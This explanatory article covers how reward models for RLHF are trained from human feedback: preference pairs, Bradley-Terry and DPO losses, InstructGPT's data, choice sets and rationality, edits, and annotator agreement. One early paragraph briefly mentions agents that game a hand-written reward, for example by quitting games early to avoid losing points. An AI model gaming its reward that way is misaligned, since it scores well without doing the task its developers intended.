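# Sources and forms of human feedback for training reward models

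## What a reward model is and who supplies its data

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a numerical score for how good the output is. Developers train it on human input, then use its scores either to pick the best of several outputs or to train the system that produced them. That system is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has been a standard part of building chatbots since 2022.

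Some tasks don't need human feedback. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. But no such program can grade a short poem. In *Lecture 8*, Nathan Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asked the audience which was better. Most readers will have a preference, but few could write down the rule behind it. Advice, summaries and tone of voice are hard to grade for the same reason. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) argues that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

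A developer can still try to write the formula by picking something measurable that usually goes along with quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ways this tends to fail. Some agents collect intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid losing points. They score well on the formula but fail at the task. Learning the score from people avoids some of this. It relies on the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert, in *Preference Data*, treats as a core intuition of the field.

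### One prompt, from annotator to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the reader should check a recent source. An annotator (anyone who supplies feedback for training) prefers the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair.

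The pair doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. The annotator may have cared about the correct name or the caveat, or the longer answer may just have looked more thorough. A reward model can only separate these explanations if it is trained on many other pairs in which they would lead to different choices. The preferred answer also isn't necessarily correct, since the annotator might have faced two wrong answers and picked the less bad one.

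To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on thousands of pairs of answers until it tends to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. Next, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers during training, which makes the method affordable because a limited number of human judgments can guide the policy on any number of outputs.

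The reward model is reliable only on outputs that resemble the ones people judged. A policy whose outputs differ greatly from those may produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

That starting point normally comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which someone assembles prompts with good answers and trains the model on them. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of an example answer, given the words before it. The model learns to imitate the examples, but it doesn't learn how much worse a different answer would have been.

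### Two losses, and a way around the reward model

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For preference pairs the usual choice comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. With r(a) and r(b) for the scores of outputs a and b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

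The loss on a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 0.5, a difference of 1.5. If the annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, P is about 0.82 and the loss is 0.20, and training widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator preferred the Zuma answer, P is about 0.18 and the loss is 1.70, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient on the score difference about four and a half times as large.

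The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same loss, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own.

Numerical ratings need a different loss, usually squared error. If an annotator rates answer a as y and the model predicts the score r(a), the loss is (r(a) − y)². For a rating of 4 out of 5 and a predicted score of 3.2, the loss is 0.64. When two annotators rate the same answer 3 and 5, the score with the smallest total loss is their average, 4. Ratings therefore set the scale of the scores, which pairwise comparisons leave undetermined, but only if annotators use the numbers in the same way.

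Lambert reports that most developers train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary information. They can also turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, but this loses information. Developers commonly discard information from comparisons too. In its early work, Anthropic let annotators indicate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but kept only which answer they preferred for training, so slight and strong preferences were treated the same.

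Preference pairs can also train a policy with no separate reward model at all. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective of high reward with a penalty for drift. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to answer a, π₀(a) for the probability under the starting model, and β for the strength of the penalty. For the policy that best satisfies the objective, the reward must equal

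r(a) = β ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

That last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy's own probabilities replace a separate reward model. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or 0.14. This raises P from 0.50 at the start of training to 0.53. DPO uses the same human input as reward model training, so most questions about how to collect good preference pairs apply to it too.

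### InstructGPT

OpenAI gave the pipeline its familiar form with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The amount of human work differed across the three training sets.

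| Training set | Prompts | What people added | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer | The policy, by supervised fine-tuning |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs | The reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing | The policy, using the reward model's scores |

A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there are roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. Because the model's scores had no fixed zero point, they also shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

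The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though the feedback dataset was small. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. The instructions also mattered. The team told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

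### What people do, and which people do it

InstructGPT used two of several kinds of human feedback. A person can judge outputs by rating, choosing or ranking them, or describe in words what is good or bad about an output. A person can also edit an output, which leaves a record of the text before and after, or write one from scratch, as the contractors did for the demonstrations. These forms of feedback differ in effort and in the choice set, the range of alternatives from which the person in effect selected. Any of them can start from pre-filled content, such as a suggested label, instead of a blank form.

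Feedback comes from several groups of people. Crowdworkers do small tasks through an online marketplace, while trained contractors follow a developer's detailed instructions over weeks or months. Domain experts, such as doctors or programmers, bring knowledge that the other groups lack. Users react to a product while using it for their own tasks. Readers can't infer a dataset's source from its form, because a doctor or a crowdworker could click a thumbs-up or write an essay.

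Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, show how much the source of preference data can matter. They trained three small language models on several sets of human preference pairs, all in the same format. In HelpSteer3, annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines, and models trained on it improved steadily as the data grew. SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes: a comment counts as preferred if it outscored another on the same post despite appearing later. Models trained on SHP ended up below their untrained baseline in all three model families. Votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, which is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source, because SHP also consists of forum comments rather than assistant answers.

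A single dataset can also mix sources. Arena is a public website whose visitors compare answers from two models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses 155,577 preference pairs from it. About 5.5% of Arena's preference data is tagged "expert", and Arena has flagged thousands of examples as the work of bots or adversarial users.

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the best-known commercial models. Companies disclose few details. A system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by ConductAtlas, mentions workers engaged through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic (2026) says the training data for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback, but does not specify whether any of that feedback is used to train a reward model.

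### Human and AI labels together

A language model can also label preference pairs. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a pair that language models both wrote and labelled costs one to two cents. At budgets up to $1,000, the synthetic data matched or beat every human source on helpfulness, though its gains levelled off within a few hundred dollars. At $13,000, human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarization for none. Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data did not beat spending it all on the better of the two. These results call for some caution because a language model also judged them, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. Two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task and found that it agreed with them about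 as often as they agreed with each other.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide machine labelling. They started from 40 million existing preference pairs. People verified a small "gold" set, language models labelled further pairs after being shown similar gold examples, and the process kept 26 million pairs. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The human annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgment themselves. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the full procedure with tools.

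The two findings can be reconciled because the teams studied different questions. Banerjee's team compared the value per dollar of human and synthetic pairs, while the Skywork team examined how much a modest number of careful human labels can improve a large set of cheap ones. The Skywork approach seems the more promising use of people's time. Some developers collect no new human labels. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, uses an existing Skywork reward model. The leading companies have not disclosed how they balance human and AI labels in their latest models.

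### Why the outputs should come from the current policy

Whoever does the labelling, the usual advice is to label outputs from the policy being trained or from a closely related model. In the South African example, once the policy has stopped answering "Jacob Zuma", a pair that trains the reward model to reject that answer is of little further use. The policy now produces several correct answers, and the reward model needs data on which of them people prefer.

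Ouyang and colleagues describe a repeating loop in which they collect comparisons on the best current policy, train a new reward model, and then train a new policy, though most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. Lambert considers such fresh data important for RLHF but concedes that the need for it is poorly documented. Demonstrations need not come from the current policy, because supervised fine-tuning does not rely on comparing the model's own outputs.

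An off-the-shelf reward model only partly meets the requirement. In *Rufus-Air*, it scores the policy's own latest outputs, but it was trained on judgments of text that other models wrote. A team can buy labels for its own model's outputs, but these become outdated. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which a team that cannot use each batch promptly ends up paying for comparisons between outputs its model no longer produces.

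## What each form of feedback implies about the reward

The Bradley–Terry formula covers a choice between two outputs, but annotators also write answers from scratch and edit existing ones. To train on these, a developer needs an account of what they imply about the reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any piece of feedback as a choice in which the person picked approximately the best of the available options. What a learner can infer about the reward therefore depends on those options.

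For a robot, behaviour here means a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through. For a chatbot, it means an answer to a prompt.

The *choice set*, C, contains everything the person could have given as feedback. A comparison has an explicit choice set, the two answers on the screen, while a demonstration has an implicit one, every answer the person could have written. An implicit set lets people choose from more options than anyone could list for them, but the analyst never sees the set and may misjudge what it contains.

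The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to behaviour, because only behaviour has a reward. It changes nothing for comparisons and demonstrations, where the chosen answer is already the behaviour. A comment such as "cite a source" has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues map an instruction to all the behaviours consistent with it, treat each as equally likely, and use their average reward. They map switching a robot off to the robot standing still from that moment on.

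The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks options with higher reward. The three fit together like this:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The probability that a person chooses an option is the exponential of β times its reward, divided by the sum of the same exponential over every option in the choice set. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Doubling β while halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether a person is careless or nearly indifferent.

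Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Of all the probability distributions with that shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A smaller ε gives a larger β. The entropy argument makes the formula a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people actually choose this way.

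### Four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β = 1. The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09.

An annotator who compares A with B picks B with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. An annotator who could write any of the four writes D with probability 20.09 / 31.19, or 0.64. An annotator who receives A as a draft, and could keep it or edit it into B or C, produces C with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. If the analyst counts only the draft and the final version as options, the calculated probability of C is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88.

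These are probabilities of the feedback given the rewards, so a learner has to use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards from the feedback. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about the rewards by the probability of the feedback under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The feedback is evidence only if its probability differs between hypotheses, so a probability of 0.88 doesn't by itself make the edit stronger evidence than 0.67 would.

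A rival hypothesis swaps the rewards of B and D, so that A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1, and B is the best answer. The learner initially assigns the two hypotheses equal probability.

| Observation | Assumed choice set | Probability if D is best | Probability if B is best | Belief that D is best, from 50% | Orderings left, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B chosen over A | A, B | 0.73 | 0.95 | 43% | 12 |
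| D written from scratch | A, B, C, D | 0.64 | 0.09 | 88% | 6 |
| A edited into C | A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.26 | 72% | 8 |
| A edited into C | A, C | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% | 12 |

The last column shows what each observation would rule out if the annotator never made mistakes. Four answers have 24 possible orderings from worst to best (ignoring ties). Choosing B over A rules out the half in which A is better. Writing D rules out every ordering in which D isn't the best.

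### Two readings of an edit

The two rows for the edit describe the same event under two readings, which Jeon and colleagues call *correction* and *improvement*. A correction is a choice among all the changes the person could have made, so the edit implies that C is at least as good as both A and B. In their main example, a person pushes a robot's arm, the choice set holds every possible push, and the grounding function turns a push into a smoothly deformed version of the original path. An improvement is a choice between just the original and the improved version, so the edit implies only that C is at least as good as A.

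Whether the learner can tell the two hypotheses in the table apart depends on which options it assumes the annotator had. Both hypotheses give A and C the same rewards, so only the annotator's passing over B can separate them. Adding more options doesn't necessarily help. If D was also available, the annotator passed over both B and D, and the belief returns to 50%.

Later researchers have mostly taken the improvement reading. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, model a correction as a choice between the corrected version and the original. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also train on corrections as pairs. The improvement reading discards information, but what remains is likely to be true. The correction reading adds that C beats B, which holds only if the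 annotator could have produced B and would have noticed if it was better. For text, the possible edits are endless and nobody recorded which ones the annotator considered, so the improvement reading seems the better default.

As with any preference pair, neither reading explains why C is better. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out the same problem in robotics, where a single correction to a robot's motion changes many features. In their method, the person instead moves an object in the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the reason for the edit must involve that object. A rough equivalent for text would be to ask annotators for one kind of change at a time.

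A choice gives no evidence about anything that all the options share. In an example grid world from Jeon and colleagues, a demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because some of the alternative paths don't get there. A correction doesn't show this, because every corrected path ends at the goal.

### Do demonstrations carry more information?

The table seems to favour demonstrations, and there is a general argument for that view:

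1. Feedback is informative because of the options that the person passed over.
2. In a comparison the person passes over one option. In a demonstration the person passes over every other answer they could have written.
3. The person was able to write the best answer, and more or less did.
4. The analyst knows what else the person could have written.

So a single demonstration should give more information about the reward than a single comparison. In the example, writing D leaves 6 possible orderings, while choosing B over A leaves 12.

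Larian and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the space of possible rewards remains consistent with the feedback. With five pieces of feedback of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest region. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. This is because a perfect demonstrator, in the example of the four answers, writes D every time, so no number of demonstrations will reveal whether B is better than A. Six comparisons, one for each pair, are enough to rank all four.

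This remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application, a condition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalize in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A developer who only wants the best answer doesn't need to know how A compares with B. But the order of mediocre answers matters a good deal when training a reward model, because the model has to score whatever the policy produces, and a weak policy may produce mostly A and B.

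The proof that comparisons eventually reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do assumes that people never make mistakes. An imperfect demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one. At β = 1, the annotator in the example would write A, B, C and D in about 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% of attempts, and a learner who knew β could work out every difference in reward from those frequencies. This is mostly of theoretical interest, since hardly anyone would pay for hundreds of demonstrations for the same prompt.

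The proof also allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, while a correction must start where the original trajectory did. Preference pairs for language models normally share a prompt, and therefore a starting point. When they do, unlimited comparisons and unlimited corrections imply the same inequalities, so comparisons keep their advantage over demonstrations but not over corrections.

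The developer's choice of comparisons also matters. In another of Larian and colleagues' tests, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava. Randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so many of the comparisons provided little information. Emergency stops, the least informative type of feedback in the theoretical analysis, did better here because people pressed stop just before the agent reached the lava.

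### When the best answer is out of reach

The argument for demonstrations assumes that the person could have produced the best answer. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is hard to control, and even their best attempt spills some of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have shown any motion will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

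The same thing happens with the four answers. Suppose the annotator can write only A or B, and writes B. An analyst who assumes that all four were possible mistakes the annotator's lack of skill for a preference, and lowers the probability that D is best from 50% to 12%. With the correct choice set, A and B, it would fall only to 43%.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks the best available option, overestimating the set of available options can make a learner certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating it can at worst teach the learner nothing. They therefore advise assuming a small set, built from the person's own demonstrations plus noisier or simpler versions of them. Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long, because people who are trying to teach rarely demonstrate the worst options available to them. In a version of the coffee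 example with two possible motions and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse motion in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the opposite advice. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. They simulated five kinds of mismatch between the real and the assumed choice set, with 24 cases of each. For each case they measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the one from the correct set.

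Median regret was zero for every kind of wrong choice set, so the error often did no harm. One kind was much worse than the rest, with a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of nearly 25. In this kind, the assumed set included the best option, which was unavailable to the person, and left out other options that the person did have. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the assumed set, which leads the learner to infer the opposite of the true reward. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since that makes this combination less likely.

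The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues also found harm, with a mean regret of 0.23, when the best option was out of reach and the assumed set contained all of the person's options plus others, as in the coffee example. The worst cases were so bad because the analyst credited the person with better options than they had and overlooked the bad ones they had avoided. A sensible rule is to include many worse alternatives and few better ones. Similarly, when Metz, Geiszl and colleagues turned demonstrations into training pairs, pairing each demonstration with random behaviour worked better than pairing it with other imperfect attempts. The drawback is that a learner trained only to prefer D to gibberish still can't distinguish D from C.

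### How reliable is each form of feedback?

The comparison so far has used β = 1 for every form of feedback. Writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one, so people may well make more mistakes in demonstrations than in comparisons. Jeon and colleagues allow for this by giving each form its own β when they combine several. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies how to estimate β and what happens when the estimate is wrong.

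Researchers can calibrate β by telling a person which reward to aim for, collecting feedback, and finding the β that makes the feedback most probable. Because they know the reward, they can distinguish carelessness from near-indifference between the options. In simulations with very noisy feedback, a fitted β led to much better inferences than the usual default of 1.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator writes C by mistake instead of D, and the learner is undecided between the true rewards and a rival in which the rewards for C and D are swapped. The learner's belief in the true rewards falls from 50% to 27% at β = 1, to 5% at β = 3, and to less than 0.01% at β = 10. A learner whose β is too high treats a single slip as near proof, whereas one whose β is too low is slow to draw conclusions. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when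 no good estimate is available.

They also found that demonstrations can lose their advantage even when β is the same for every form. With highly rational people, demonstrations were the most informative, but with very noisy people, comparisons were. A noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a large set, and many of the possible picks give little information about the reward. A comparison can offer just the two options that would best separate the remaining hypotheses. This weakens the case for the common recipe of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues' simulations had supported that recipe, but they treated every choice as error-free.

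Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which form of feedback to request. The study was small, and the team had deliberately made the demonstration controls hard to use. It shows that a difference in β between forms of feedback matters when one exists, but doesn't measure how large that difference is for people writing and judging text.

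β also describes only one kind of error. It covers random slips, which become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Someone with a consistent bias makes the same mistake every time, and lowering β only tells the learner to trust that person less. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped with short-sighted demonstrators but not with overly optimistic ones, who overrated the chances of good outcomes.

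More recent work varies β within a single form. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability that the preferred answer in a pair reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β for that pair accordingly. If an annotator avoids the bias that a question invites, the label keeps its full weight. They tested this on questions with known good answers, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The models they trained this way chose biased answers less often than models trained with a fixed β. The labels were simulated, so the result is little evidence of how often real annotators make such errors. They also cite earlier work that varies β with annotators' expertise.

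### Replaced and untouched drafts

The interpretation of a rewrite depends on the choice set. For example, an annotator might receive draft A, delete all of it and write D. If the annotator was free to write any of the four answers, the probability of D is 0.64, exactly as for a demonstration, even though the record contains a draft and a final version, as an edit would. An analyst who reads the record as an improvement gets 0.95 and learns only that D is at least as good as A. The demonstration reading already implies this, so a developer who trains on the rewrite both ways counts some of the evidence twice. The draft may still have made the choice set smaller than it would have been with a blank page, if reading A kept the annotator from thinking of certain answers.

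The decision to rewrite is also informative. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between forms of feedback a *meta-choice* and suggest treating it as evidence like any other. If the annotator could have reached C with a few changes but went to the trouble of writing D, then D is probably much better than C. The basic formula can't represent this because it has no term for effort.

In the other case, the annotator leaves draft A untouched. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, call this an *empty edit*. If we treat it as an improvement, we compare A with itself, which gives a probability of 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the reward model learns nothing. If we treat it as a correction, it implies that A is at least as good as any version the annotator could have produced by editing it. Jeon and colleagues reason this way about the off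 switch, where leaving the robot running is also a choice. Misra and colleagues also consider scoring drafts by how much the user changed, which gives an untouched draft the best possible score.

In the example, A is the worst of the four answers. If editing were effortless and the annotator could change A into B or C, they would leave A alone only 9% of the time, so an untouched draft would be fairly strong evidence in its favour. If the effort of making any change offsets two points of reward, that probability rises to 42% and the evidence is much weaker. An annotator who never read the draft effectively had only one option, leaving it alone. This has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so it provides no evidence. Before treating an untouched draft as approval, a developer needs separate evidence that the annotator read it and could have improved it.

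## Independent ratings, comparisons and rankings

The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity of an untouched draft is to ask for a judgment without providing a draft. A *fresh judgment* is a rating, comparison or ranking by someone who sees the prompt and the outputs, but no proposed label, reference answer, or verdict from another person or a model. A judgment is still fresh if the annotator looks up a fact or follows written guidelines. For example, an annotator who reads that correctness matters more than formatting still has to decide which output is more correct.

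When raters score an output from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, they measure how close it comes to that answer, so they aren't judging it afresh even though nobody has suggested a score. A good output that takes another approach will tend to lose marks, and if the reference answer contains a mistake, every rater who trusts it will repeat the mistake. These drawbacks may be acceptable for an arithmetic problem, which has only one correct result, but probably not for advice or a poem.

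Suppose a rater gives one summary of a news article a 4 and then rates a second summary of the same article. The second judgment is fresh, since the 4 was the rater's own verdict on a different output. The first rating may still affect the second, for instance if a mediocre summary looks good after a terrible one. Freshness only describes what the rater has seen. Two judgments are *independent* if knowing the error in one wouldn't help predict the error in the other. Consecutive ratings by one person can be fresh without being independent, and so can ratings of the same output by two people who took the same training course.

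Independent labels aren't always the most accurate. Skywork's annotators produced more useful labels when they used search engines and AI assistants. Those labels weren't independent, though, if an assistant had indicated which answer was better. Independence becomes an advantage when a developer combines several labels.

### From judgments to training data

A *rating* scores each output separately, while a *comparison* records only which of two outputs is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators first scored each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one. To train on the ratings, the team combined several annotators' scores and fitted a reward model to the combined scores with squared error.

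Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its 2023 Llama 2 chatbot. Annotators wrote a prompt, received answers from two variants of the model and chose the better one. Meta kept the task this simple mainly to get more varied prompts. Annotators also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

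Annotators comparing two answers would otherwise have to pick a winner even when both were terrible, so Wang and colleagues added the option "neither response is valid" and left those verdicts out of training. They didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences.

The training loss can use the strength of a preference in several ways. Let g be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and let m run from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not use m. Meta's version subtracts a margin from g that is larger for stronger preferences, so a strongly preferred answer needs a bigger score difference to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled version that multiplies the ordinary loss by m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data.

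| Loss | g = 1, "slightly better" | g = 1, "much better" | g = −3, "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| With margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 | 9.15 |

In the middle column, the model has the order right, but the margin version still penalizes it heavily for not separating the scores by 3. The scaled version penalizes the model most heavily when it scores a clearly better response below the worse one. The scaled version scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, and the other versions each scored 91.5. The team chose its training settings by their RewardBench scores, so a gap of about a point is only modest evidence that the scaled version is better.

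Splitting a *ranking* into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, exaggerates the evidence because the pairs overlap. Anyone who puts D above C and C above B has already put D above B. For example, suppose an annotator correctly ranks the four answers A, B, C and D from earlier, which have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the ranking is modelled as choosing the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two, its probability is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.31. If all four answers were equally good, the probability would be 1 in 24, so the ranking is 7.5 times as likely under the true rewards as under equal ones. Treating the six pairs as separate comparisons raises that ratio to 18.5.

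### Why converted ratings make poor comparisons

Wang and colleagues got disappointing results in early experiments when they turned ratings into pairs by subtracting one score from the other. They suspect that people who score answers one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable, but subtracting their scores gives a tie. In their data, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

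The published tests only partly support this explanation. The team started with a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench. It scored 92.9 after further training on ratings converted into pairs, and 93.7 after further training on real comparisons. But the starting model had already learned from those same ratings, so they had little to add in any format. The test shows that comparisons contain something ratings lack, which is a slightly different point.

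A cleaner experiment used DPO to train a chatbot on either real comparisons or pairs converted from ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge and corrects for answer length, the chatbot started at 38.1 and scored 40.4 with real comparisons and 32.6 with converted ratings. On Arena Hard, a harder benchmark, it fell from 55.7 to 52.8 with real comparisons and to 47.7 with converted ratings. Real comparisons did better on both benchmarks, though DPO on this dataset wasn't a clear success with either kind of data.

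Ratings work about as well as comparisons when a developer uses them as ratings. A reward model trained to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0, and the best one trained only on comparisons reached 92.7. Training on ratings first and then comparisons raised the score to 93.7. If the budget allows only one format, the choice probably matters less than the quality of the labels. Ratings are more convenient for filtering a dataset by an absolute standard, while comparisons suit a policy that must choose among its own answers.

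### How much annotators agree

Developers often calculate agreement figures after removing labels that disagree, so the figures can overstate how much annotators agreed. The usual statistic is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, and kappa for the raw comparisons was 0.489. They then kept only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

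Suppose five annotators give −3, −3, −2, 3 and 3, where −3 means the first answer is much better and 3 means the second is. The procedure keeps the first three labels and records a strong, nearly unanimous preference for the first answer, although two of the five annotators strongly preferred the second. Filtering improved the reward model. Its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 without the limit on spread, and to 92.3 when all the labels were included as well. The filter is therefore a reasonable training choice, but the kappa of 0.878 reflects the filtering as much as the annotators' agreement.

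The same caution applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor dataset. It has 40,476 samples, each labelled by three to five independent annotators, and covers general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. Annotators chose among the same seven options and wrote a brief reason. They could search the internet but not use language models. Kappa was 0.890, again after the team had removed outlying labels and samples on which annotators were divided.

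The annotators came from two companies and used the scale differently. Those from Scale AI, who labelled the English and code samples, mostly called one answer "better". Those from Translated, who labelled the other languages, tended to choose "slightly better", and more of their samples averaged to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer who uses preference strength in the loss shouldn't assume that "better" means the same thing in both sets.

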